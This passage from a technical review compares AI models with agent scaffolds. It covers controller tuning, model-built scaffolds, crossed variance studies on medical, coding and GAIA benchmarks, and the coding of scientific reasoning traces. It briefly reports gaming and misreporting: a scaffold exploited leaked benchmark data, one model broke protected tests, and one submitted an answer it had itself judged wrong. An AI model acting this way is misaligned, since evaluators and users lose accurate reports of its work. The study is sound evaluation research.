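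The main classical competitor is Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning (VRFT), a method published in 2002 that uses no language model. An engineer drives the pumps through one series of random steps, records the levels and chooses a response time, τ, for the controlled plant. A least-squares calculation then gives the four gains.

| Source of the starting gains | Cost before refinement | Cost after refinement | Successful after refinement |
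|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced gains chosen by hand | – | 28.0 | 0 of 10 |
| Model, original example | 16.9 | 12.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Model, neutral example | 13.86 (five runs) | – | – |
| VRFT, τ chosen by trying 11 values | 14.2 (one experiment) | 11.12 | 10 of 10 |
| VRFT, τ chosen by the model | As high as 46 | 11.19 | 8 of 10 |
| VRFT, τ chosen by a median rule | – | 11.17 | 10 of 10 |

The optimiser failed from every balanced start and succeeded from every start the model proposed, so the scaffolded model contributed something useful. But VRFT gave a better final result, 11.1 against 12.0, with fewer simulations, and Shu and colleagues recommend trying VRFT first.

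That comparison is slightly unfair to the model, because the 12.0 comes from refining proposals made with the original example. Before refinement, the model with the neutral example did about as well as VRFT (13.86 against 14.2), and two of its five runs had reached the region where VRFT finds its best solutions. Refining the proposals made with the neutral example might have closed the gap.

A rule replaced the model most directly in the choice of τ. Qwen3-14B had to propose a value from a summary of how long the levels took to respond to each step, and it gave a usable one in 8 of 10 runs. The median of the same response times was usable in all 10, and the results after refinement were equally good. The difference in reliability could be due to chance, and in both failures the model ran out of tokens before answering, so it never chose a bad value. Any τ from 60 to 600 seconds led to nearly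 the same result after refinement, so success at this step is not evidence that the model reasoned about control.

Simple rules did not always work. One that set each gain in inverse proportion to the pump's measured effect succeeded in only 1 of 15 configurations. A more elaborate rule simulated 40 combinations of gains, varying which loop was dominant and by what ratio, then refined the best one. It reached a cost of 12.15 with 198 simulations, whereas the model and optimiser together used about 420. But a person had chosen the range of ratios, and the right ratio happened to fall inside it. A rule can contain its author's knowledge of the answer just as a prompt can, so the experimenter should settle the rule before seeing which solutions work.

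All of this concerns one simulated plant. On a larger plant with three loops, the model and optimiser needed about 294 simulations, while a general search method needed about 2,400. But Shu and colleagues did not try VRFT on the larger plant.

### Scaffolds written by stronger models

The knowledge in a scaffold can also come from another model, as it did in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. In each of its 72 runs, a builder model received 195 labelled questions, tested and revised a scaffold on them, and submitted it for a target model to use on 3,900 hidden questions. In 57 of the runs, the target was GPT-5.4-mini, which scored 0.488 without a scaffold and 0.763 on average with one. Its average ranged from 0.563 with scaffolds built by Grok-0.1 to 0.875 with those built by GPT-5.5. The target and the questions were the same, so these differences came from the builder and its working environment.

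Many of the scaffolds contained code that answered questions without calling the target model. In one run, code and rules written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically every question, with an accuracy of 0.879. The target, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed almost nothing to that score, so the run was in effect an unintended simple-rule control. In the best run, which had an accuracy of 0.912, code and rules answered 86% of the questions.

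Across the runs with such records, the share of questions answered this way correlated with accuracy at 0.72. Some of that correlation may be because stronger builders write both more code and better prompts. The share also varied by task, averaging about 94% for a set of short stories whose wording largely reveals who saw what, and about 36% for a set based on conversations between several people.

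GPT-5.4-mini also wrote scaffolds for itself, which is a useful control. These raised its average score by 0.193, half of the 0.387 it gained from GPT-5.5's scaffolds. So about half of the larger gain required only labelled examples and the chance to turn them into a program, while the other half depended on having the stronger model write the scaffold.

A further control is to have the builder answer the questions itself. *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (2026), which tests scaffolds of model-written code on multiple-choice questions, lists this among the controls it lacks, because it would show how much of the result came from the builder's existing knowledge. The comparison is available for one builder in the 72 runs, Gemini-3.5-flash, which scored 0.761 when it answered directly. Its scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini to 0.813. Gemini had used labelled examples to write procedures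 that were more reliable than its own direct answers, so the scaffolds did more than pass on answers it could already give.

### A scaffold may still need a capable model

Even when a scaffold contains expert knowledge, the system still needs a model to apply it. The clearest evidence comes from Six and colleagues, who kept the description, demonstrations, prompts and planner the same and changed only the model that wrote the simulation. The table shows how often each system succeeded in the lava environment and in one where the agent must find a key and unlock a door.

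| Model | Lava | Locked door |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 83% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 50% |

The description was essential in the lava environment, but it barely helped the weakest model. Ning and colleagues found a milder version of this when they reversed the roles in their review experiment. Drafts by the stronger model usually helped the weaker one, which could therefore use solutions it could not reliably produce.

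Sometimes the model also seems to supply knowledge that the scaffold lacks. In Block, neither the description nor the demonstrations show whether a gripper that tries to move past the last column stays where it is or reappears at the other end. After the first stage of refinement, 8 of 10 programs correctly had it stay. Six and colleagues point out that the model may just favour that convention. Guessing between the two would often do nearly as well, and the description contains a hint, an instruction to work out "when an action does nothing". The result is weak evidence that the model supplied the knowledge, but it illustrates the kind of detail to look for, one that is correct and appears nowhere in the prompt.

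In the opposite case, a model cannot write the expert part itself. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of agents on investment tasks, models wrote their own procedures before starting work. They loaded these procedures in 97.7% of runs (excluding one model), but the procedures rarely improved accuracy. *FinSkillBench* attributes this to the fact that procedures written on the spot lack the tested scripts and precise guidance on data found in validated instructions.

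The reply's strength depends on what happens when a simple rule or a weak model replaces the capable model. It fails for the scaffold whose code answered almost every question, because no capable model was needed once the code existed. It holds for the lava environment, although Qwen3 14B might have fully understood the description there and still written a faulty simulation because it lacked programming ability. Asking it questions about the described rules, without having it write code, would help show which ability it lacked.

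## Comparing every model with every scaffold

Changing one model's scaffold can show how much the change affects that model's performance. Testing whether the scaffold matters more than the choice of model requires a crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold. Most crossed studies concern coding agents. One covers medical tasks, which are closer to specialist reasoning, and none includes a full symbolic interface. These studies compare complete scaffolds with one another, so similar scores would not show that a model does as well without any scaffold.

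### Splitting the differences between scores

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of a single run as a sum:

y_mhr = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε_mhr

Here y_mhr is the average score over all tasks when model m works in scaffold h on run r, and μ is the average of all these scores. The model effect α_m is the model's average minus μ, and the scaffold effect β_h is the scaffold's average minus μ. Adding μ, α_m and β_h gives a predicted score for each pair. The interaction γ_mh is the pair's actual average minus that prediction, so it is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The last term, ε_mhr, is the variation between reruns of the same pair.

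Squaring each of the four effects and adding the squares over all runs gives four sums. If every pair has the same number of runs, they add up exactly to the total variation:

SS_total = SS_model + SS_scaffold + SS_interaction + SS_rerun

Each sum divided by the total is a variance share. An invented example with two models and two scaffolds makes this concrete.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
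|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| Model B | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Average | 50 | 70 | 60 |

The model averages are 15 points from the overall average of 60, and the scaffold averages are 10 points from it. Without interaction, A would score 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 in scaffold X. It scores 40, so the interaction is 5 points, and it is the same size in the other three cells. The sums of squares are 4 × 15² = 900 for the model, 4 × 10² = 400 for the scaffold and 4 × 5² = 100 for the interaction.

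Now suppose that the experimenter adds a weak model, C, which scores 10 in X and 20 in Y.

| Source of differences | A and B only | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 900 (64.3%) | 3,600 (86.7%) |
| Scaffold | 400 (28.6%) | 417 (10.0%) |
| Interaction | 100 (7.1%) | 133 (3.2%) |

A's and B's scores are unchanged, so moving from X to Y still gains 10 points for A and 30 for B. The scaffold's sum has risen slightly, but the scaffold's share of the total fell by almost two thirds because C's low scores made the total much larger.

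The example has one score per pair, so it cannot separate interaction from luck. If A happened to do unusually well in X that day, the formula would count this as interaction. Repeated runs allow a separate estimate of the noise, although some of it still ends up in the other shares. With five models, five scaffolds and three runs, as in *MedicalHarness*, chance alone would make the interaction sum about a third as large as the rerun sum. (The ratio of the degrees of freedom is 4 × 4 to 25 × 2, or 16 to 50.)

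Wang and colleagues also use a ratio that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Its numerator is the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over models. Its denominator is the variance of each scaffold's scores across models, averaged over scaffolds. The ratio is 125 / 250 = 0.5 for A and B, and about 0.15 when C is included. Both averages include the interaction, so the ratio exceeds 1 only when the scaffold's sum of squares is larger than the model's.

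### Five models and five scaffolds on medical tasks

The tasks in *MedicalHarness* come from four public benchmarks. In MedTool, an agent reads a patient's record, decides which clinical calculators apply and reports their results. In MedMemory, it answers a question from the records of 70 to 100 past consultations. MedPlanning has longer tasks, such as finding every clinical trial a patient qualifies for, and MedWeb has administrative tasks across several hospital and insurance websites. Five open-weight models ran all 107 tasks three times in each of five scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, for a total of 8,025 runs.

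| Environment | Model share | Scaffold share | Interaction share | Rerun share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| MedMemory | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| MedPlanning | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| MedWeb | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| Average | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

Wang and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the variance to the scaffold and interaction shares combined. That sum is a reasonable measure of how much the choice of scaffold can matter, but the interaction depends just as much on the model. Adding it to the model's share instead would bring that share to 69%. In MedPlanning, there may be hardly any interaction, because rerun noise alone would produce a share of about 13%, compared with the 14.1% observed.

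The scaffold mattered most in MedMemory, where the difficulty is finding one fact in a record too long for the model to read at once. It mattered least in MedTool, which requires more clinical judgement. This is only weak evidence that the model supplies most of the domain reasoning, because no configuration averaged more than 0.16 out of 1 on MedTool, so the comparison is mostly between models that failed at almost everything and models that failed slightly less often.

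The choice of models changed the results here, as it did in the invented example. In MedMemory, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with the three featured in the main comparison. An evaluator who tested only those three would have concluded that the scaffold mattered more than the model. Wang and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 7.8 on coding tasks, using three frontier models and three configurations of one scaffold.

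A low score can also mean that the agent never delivered an answer. In MedTool, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B delivered one in 46% of its runs with one scaffold and 100% with another. To see whether the quality of the answers also differed, Wang and colleagues compared scores on the questions that a model had answered in every scaffold. For eight of the ten combinations of model and environment in MedTool and MedMemory, these scores differed between scaffolds by 0.02 to 0.06. Five of those eight are from MedTool, where scores were too low to differ much. The three from MedMemory are better evidence, since their scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. In those three, the scaffold mostly affected whether the agent delivered an answer rather than whether the answer was right. The scores for the other two combinations, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7-Flash in MedMemory, differed by about 0.3.

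To find out which parts of a scaffold produce such differences, Wang and colleagues built their own scaffold with three parts they could switch off. When they removed the summaries that replace old history, Qwen's score in MedWeb fell from 0.44 to 0.05 because 67 of 72 runs exceeded the input limit. They had deliberately set this limit low, and the commercial and open-source scaffolds summarised history in only 2–5% of runs. When they hid the tools behind a search function, Qwen found the right tools but called them in a way the scaffold rejected. In MedTool, this tripled its token use without changing its score. Neither part contains medical knowledge, so even a large effect from one of them is little evidence of where the clinical reasoning comes from.

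### Gaps of up to 30 points

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* is the most detailed crossed study to find large effects. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Jason Starace ran each of five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three planned attempts at each question. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before acting. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions.

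| Model | Failed requests counted as wrong | Failed requests left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap, between 56% with the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, depends on how the analysis treats a software fault that affected only the Anthropic models. The fault occurred when a model fetched certain web pages, and it affected the two planning scaffolds most. Counting the affected runs as wrong penalises those scaffolds for a fault unrelated to their design. Leaving the runs out may overstate their accuracy, because questions that require fetching difficult pages are probably harder than average. For Opus, a fair estimate of the gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

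The ReAct loop also had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The largest gap therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools, as *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* acknowledges. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may help less when the model already reasons at length before it acts.

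Another drawback of subtracting the worst score from the best is that chance alone would produce a gap even if all three scaffolds were equally good. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 points is therefore weak evidence that the scaffold affected its score. The evidence that scaffolds affected models differently is stronger, because a regression on individual attempts found a clear interaction between model and scaffold under every way of treating the failed requests.

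*How good is your harness?* separates model and scaffold effects on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. It finds that choosing the best scaffold improves performance about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with particular models. The size of each improvement depends on how bad the alternatives are, so the comparison applies only to the models and scaffolds that people had tried on this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also cite a case in which changing only the scaffold raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%.

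*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), has a broader but less complete design. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. They write that scaffolds "dramatically impact both accuracy and cost". But many of the benchmarks have only one scaffold, usually one that specialists had built for that benchmark, and others have two. Because HAL doesn't test every combination, we can't use the formulas above to calculate how much of the difference in its results comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. HAL also showed that a scaffold can gain an unfair advantage. The few-shot agent for the airline tasks in τ-bench had access to leaked data, and Kapoor and colleagues dropped it after the leak was found in the logs.

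Even among HAL's benchmarks, changing the scaffold alters the ranking of models more on some than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates the agreement between scaffolds on a scale where values near 1 mean the scaffolds rank the models alike. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where they operate websites. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58, so the ranking there could be anything from arbitrary to moderately stable.

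### Changing the scaffold or running it again

A gap between two scaffolds is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's average ranged from 0.400 to 0.667 across scaffolds, a difference of four tasks. But when Sonnet 4.6 repeated the same tasks in the same scaffold, its average rose from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. The ReAct scaffold was the worst for all three models, which a single lucky run would not explain, but how much worse it is remains very uncertain.

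In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) of Shandong University ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems, and the 45 hardest were treated as a separate group. As a baseline for comparison, they repeated runs with nothing changed and counted how many tasks switched between pass and fail. They also scored how similar the sets of files the agents edited were, with 1 meaning exactly the same files.

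| What changed between two runs | Hard tasks with a different outcome (median) | Similarity of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| Scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
| Model | 26% | 0.74 |

By both measures, changing the scaffold changed the results about as much as rerunning the same scaffold did. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every call and mini-SWE-agent sends 800, yet the same model mostly edited the same files with either one. On the larger group of tasks, the average difference between these two scaffolds across four models was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

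This bound does not hold for each model separately. With 45 tasks, a comparison of two scaffolds would miss a real difference of 13 points about half the time. Even a comparison on 445 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 5 points or more. A single run can mislead even at that size, as the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash show. In its first run, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs together, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

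Liu and Han did find effects in particular pairings. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger group of tasks, probably because it does not ask a model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. This ended 34 of its runs, 33 of which failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks in two runs, but by less than 2 on the others. A researcher who tested only one of these models would have ranked the scaffolds with some confidence, but results from the other model would have contradicted that ranking.

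Reruns are also needed to interpret differences between scaffolds on individual tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks from CORE-Bench in each of two scaffolds. Each scaffold failed on six tasks that the other solved, and both failed on one, so their results differed on 12 tasks. If the failures were independent, the results would differ on about 11.5 tasks on average, so sharing a model did not make the failures overlap more than chance would. The scaffolds did lead the model to use different strategies, but some of the 12 differences would probably have appeared between two runs of one scaffold.

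*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested longer coding work, in which an agent handles a chain of requests on the same project. It moved four models from mini-SWE-agent to each of three fuller scaffolds, and no model's pass rate rose in any of them. The verdict stayed the same for 67% to 90% of chains. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke protected tests in 36% to 62% of chains in the fuller scaffolds, compared with 26% in mini-SWE-agent, so a scaffold can make the work worse in a way that the pass rate might not show.

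### An average of opposite effects

A difference near zero can also hide two large ones. Arjmandi (2026, *Harness or Model?*) compared deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many developers, with the scaffold supplied by each model's own developer. He used private tasks so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. Both differences are 1.25 points, but the 95% intervals are wide. The interval for Opus runs from 10 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 in favour of Anthropic's scaffold.

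The average for Opus combines two kinds of task. On 61 tasks from existing software projects, Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind. On 19 programming-contest problems, it was 23.7 points ahead. Weighted by the number of tasks, these almost cancel:

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.2

With more contest problems in the set, the same study would have found a clear advantage for Anthropic's scaffold. Arjmandi warns that he chose this division after seeing the results. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern, since it solved every contest problem in both scaffolds. The 80 tasks were also not a random sample, because he included all 24 tasks on which the two developers' systems had disagreed in an earlier run of a larger set.

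### What the total includes

Some of the smallest reported scaffold shares are percentages of a different total variance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks and attributed 0.29% of the variance to the scaffold. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 12.4% that Wang and colleagues reported in *MedicalHarness*, which is about forty times larger. *MedicalHarness* averaged over tasks before splitting the variance, whereas *SWE-Bench Pro V2* split the variance in individual passes and failures, so its total includes the large differences between easy and hard tasks and the luck in each attempt.

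Removing those two components puts the remaining shares on roughly the same footing as the medical ones.

| Source of differences | Share of all variation in pass or fail | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% | – |
| Variation between individual attempts | 65.0% | – |
| Model | 2.65% | 80.3% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% | 8.8% |
| Interaction | 0.36% | 10.9% |

Removing the rerun share from the averages in *MedicalHarness* gives about 70% for the model, 15% for the scaffold and 15% for the interaction. The two studies still differ, but by much less than 12.4% and 0.29% suggest. Ríos-García and colleagues' shares for scientific agents, 41.4% for the model and 1.5% for the scaffold, are also hard to interpret without knowing what the total contains.

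A share of a few per cent of the variance can still reflect a difference that matters. Suppose one model passes 90% of tasks and another passes 98%, so the first fails five times as often. The overall pass rate is 94%, so the variance of individual outcomes is 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.0564. The variance between the two models is 0.04² = 0.0016, or 2.8% of the total.

In Dan and colleagues' study, the scaffold made the largest difference for Inkling, the weakest of the three models, which scored 7.5 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. The gap was 1.7 points for Kimi K3 and 0.9 for GLM-5.3, but both solved at least 96% of the tasks in nearly every scaffold and had little room to improve. The 65% for individual attempts may also include scaffold effects. Each configuration had only one counted attempt per task, so if a scaffold helps with some tasks and hurts with others, this calculation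 can't distinguish that effect from luck.

### Which models and scaffolds are in the sample

Much of the remaining disagreement between studies comes from the range of models each one tests. Liu and Han tested seven, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved about 12 of the 45 hard tasks on average, to Claude Opus 5.5, which solved about 37. Applying the formulas from *MedicalHarness* to their average pass counts gives the shares in the first column below. The second column leaves out the strongest and weakest models.

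| Source of differences | All seven models | Five models of similar strength |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 96% | 67% |
| Scaffold | 0.2% | 4% |
| Interaction and remaining rerun noise | 4% | 29% |

Both columns use the same runs. Interaction and noise replace most of the model's share, so the change doesn't support the idea that one scaffold is better in general. It explains how researchers who compare leading models with similar scores can find that the pairing of model and scaffold matters a great deal, while those who include weaker models find that it hardly matters.

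The choice of scaffolds has the opposite effect. Adding a broken scaffold, Z, in which A and B both score 0, to the invented example raises the scaffold's share from 28.6% to 83.9% and lowers the model's to 9.7%. Real scaffolds can come close to this if they do not fit the benchmark or the model. Liu and Han point to an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. The 54-point gap comes from the quality of the connection, but a table of results would show it as a difference between scaffolds.

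Repairing such problems before the experiment lowers the scaffold's share. Wang and colleagues raised one scaffold's limit on rounds of tool use from about 11 to 200, and raised another's output limit because it had cut off tool calls in 15 of the 32 MedTool tasks. Dan and colleagues patched the test environments in which two scaffolds would not install. These repairs make sense for measuring what a well-configured scaffold adds. A researcher measuring what users get from the default settings would leave the faults in and find a larger scaffold effect.

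### Success and cost

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks often use very different amounts of money or tokens. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode and gave no detectable improvement (41 passes in 90 attempts, against 36). Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one of Dan and colleagues' scaffolds and 2.6 million in another. Vats and Golev found that a model's token use per solved task varied between scaffolds by a factor of up to 40, far more than its pass rate did.

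When a benchmark limits time or tokens, such differences in resource use can become differences in success. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re ran the same OpenAI model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2. Accuracy was as much as 29.9 points lower in Terminus-2, about the same as the largest gap on GAIA. The gap closed when they gave each task a larger budget. The model could solve the tasks in either scaffold but needed longer in Terminus-2, so the original gap did not measure a difference in capability.

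How a study grades unfinished runs can change which scaffold looks better. Arjmandi stopped every run after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed. Opus reached this limit in 32 of its 160 runs with deepagents, and 11 of those passed anyway. With Anthropic's scaffold, it reached the limit once and failed. Under an earlier plan for the study, running out of time would have counted as failure. Deepagents would then have had 69 passes instead of 80, while Anthropic's scaffold would still have had 78. Anthropic's scaffold would have led by nearly 6 percentage points instead of trailing by about 1.

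## Examining the reasoning as well as the result

Crossed designs compare scores, but two systems can reach the same score by different reasoning. Suppose two agents must identify a metal ion in solution, and the answer is copper. One sees a green flame and answers "copper" at once. The other tests for barium, which also turns a flame green, by adding sulfate. No white precipitate forms, so it rules out barium and then confirms copper with ammonia. A program that scores only the answer gives both agents full marks, but only the second would have detected barium if that had been the ion.

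McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the same point about learning from observational data. Many incompatible mechanisms can fit the data about equally well, so accurate predictions do not show which one is right. An evaluator who wants to know whether an interface makes models reason alike therefore has to examine their traces. The most detailed evidence comes from studies of agents for laboratory science, with more from a particle-physics simulation and a large set of problems solved without an agent scaffold. None of these studies tests a full symbolic interface.

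### Turning a trace into a graph

Ríos-García and colleagues code a trace by giving each step a label for its role in the inquiry and then linking the steps that depend on one another. Coded this way, the careful agent's run would look roughly like this:

| Step | What happens | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent runs a flame test | Test | – |
| 2 | The flame is green | Evidence | Result of step 1 |
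| 3 | "This could be barium" | Hypothesis | Draws on step 2 |
| 4 | The agent adds sulfate | Test | Tests step 3 |
| 5 | No precipitate forms | Evidence | Result of step 4 |
| 6 | "Barium would have formed a precipitate" | Judgement | Interprets step 5, contradicts step 3 |
| 7 | "Copper also gives a green flame" | Hypothesis | Updates step 3 |
| 8 | The agent adds ammonia | Test | Tests step 7 |
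| 9 | The solution turns deep blue | Evidence | Result of step 8 |

Two more labels are update and commitment. The paper lists an update as a kind of step, but the instructions to the annotator treat it as a link from one hypothesis to the one that replaces it. Commitment means holding to an answer that the evidence does not fully support.

A program then searches the graph for patterns. Steps 3 to 7 match the pattern "revision after refutation". The quick agent's graph would contain an untested claim, which is a hypothesis with no link to a test. The program counts a result as ignored evidence if it has no link to a later step that uses it.

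This method covers only the reasoning that a model writes down. In Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati warns against trusting such reasoning too far, because models trained on nonsense reasoning steps can still give right answers.

### Eight scientific domains

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. Four mainly require following a known procedure: operating an atomic force microscope, building models of catalyst surfaces, simulating molecules, and training a program to predict material properties. Three require forming and testing hypotheses: identifying ions, working out a molecule's structure from its spectra, and inferring a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. Planning a chemical synthesis falls between the two groups.

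GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B each ran in two scaffolds. One was a ReAct loop that used tagged text. The other was structured tool calling, in which the model requests tools through the developer's own interface. Some configurations solved the guided procedural tasks reliably, but on the hardest ion-identification tasks, the best configuration (Claude with ReAct) succeeded only 28% of the time.

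The reasoning figures come from a much smaller sample, 619 tasks according to Science News. The table shows the percentage of traces that contained each pattern.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No belief updated at any point | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Evidence ignored | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis formed from evidence | 65 | 63 | 78 | 51 |
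| Claim left untested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

The text of the paper's appendix also gives figures that differ from those in the table, such as 88% for ignored evidence with both Claude and GPT-4o. The table's figures fit the overall results better.

In one failure, Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the right one, then guessed structures one at a time without consulting the list. In another, it noticed that its proposed molecule should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. It wrote that the proposal must be wrong but still submitted it.

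### How much evidence the agents ignored

The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence they ignored. Longer traces offer more opportunities to ignore evidence. If an agent has a 10% chance of ignoring each result, a trace with 10 results has a 65% chance of containing an ignored one, and a trace with 20 results has an 88% chance. Claude, the most successful model, made more tool calls than the others, which may be why it also has the highest share of traces with ignored evidence.

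The labelling may also have raised the rate of ignored evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the traces, including its own. It read 20 messages at a time and was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. If an agent used a result 30 messages after receiving it, the annotator would never see the two together. It also had to label every tool result as evidence, which would include routine confirmations that a file had been saved. This could help explain why ignored evidence was most common in the procedural domains (82%) and least common in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%).

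Three experts checked the labels and links in 25 traces and agreed with Claude's annotations 95.7% of the time. However, they reviewed only annotations that Claude had already made, so the check reveals little about links it missed, and evidence looks ignored when its link is missing. The experts also didn't agree on which annotations were wrong. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.067, although this measure is unreliable when nearly every annotation is judged correct.

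The study is still good evidence that these agents often failed to test and revise their ideas, because the individual cases are clear, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Ríos-García and colleagues did not code the work of human scientists on the same tasks, so we don't know how often a competent chemist would fail in the same ways.

### Where the 41.4% comes from

The 41.4% that the paper's abstract attributes to the model is the share of explained variance for an estimated "reasoning ability", which is not the same as the model's identity.

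To estimate this ability, Ríos-García and colleagues gave the models multiple-choice questions on each domain, some testing knowledge and some testing reasoning. They analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the respondents together:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the respondent's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger respondents from weaker ones. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 88% when a is 2.

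Another statistical model predicted success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the domain and scope of the task, the scaffold, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the tool descriptions for 0.1%. An appendix groups knowledge and reasoning ability as "model identity" and reports that together they accounted for 45.2%.

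That name is misleading because the analysis estimates a separate ability for each model in each domain, so differences between domains can count toward the "model" share. For example, all three models answered 95% of the reasoning questions on molecular simulation correctly, but only 14% to 31% of those on spectra. The total also excludes chance differences between runs, because it covers only variation in the predicted odds of success.

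The scaffold's share has a different problem. None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues compared included an interaction between model and scaffold. Averaging their published scores over the 17 combinations of domain and scope shows what this omission hides:

| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
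| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

GPT-OSS came last with ReAct but beat GPT-4o with structured tool calling. On the surface-building tasks, it failed every time with one scaffold and succeeded every time with the other. When analyzed as a crossed design, the model accounts for 77% of the variance in these six averages, the scaffold for 5% and their interaction for 18%, though these shares include any remaining chance variation. The model still matters most, but the choice of scaffold matters much more than 1.5% suggests.

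Much of this difference probably has little to do with scientific reasoning. About 41% of GPT-OSS's traces contained malformed replies, such as a missing closing tag in ReAct, and the experimenters chose not to add software to repair them. These malformed replies also weaken the coded results for GPT-OSS, because the annotator coded only ReAct traces, where the model hardly ever succeeded.

Even if the scaffold share were correct, it would apply only to a choice between two simple loops. Ríos-García and colleagues left out scaffolds that plan ahead, summarise the history or divide work among several agents. The percentages also may not describe systems in use in late 2026, because the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

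### Inserting steps from earlier runs

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a better start could help an agent succeed. They chose tasks that agents solved between 20% and 80% of the time and collected successful and failed runs. They then inserted part of an old run into the history of a new one, repeating its tool calls to get real results, and let the agent continue. The inserted part was either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two.

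When agents had to train a program to predict material properties, one or two successful steps were enough to improve on the usual success rate. When they had to identify ions or work out molecular structures, early steps gave little or no benefit, and success rose only when almost the whole solution was in place. In these two domains, late steps from a failed run reduced success to 12% or less.

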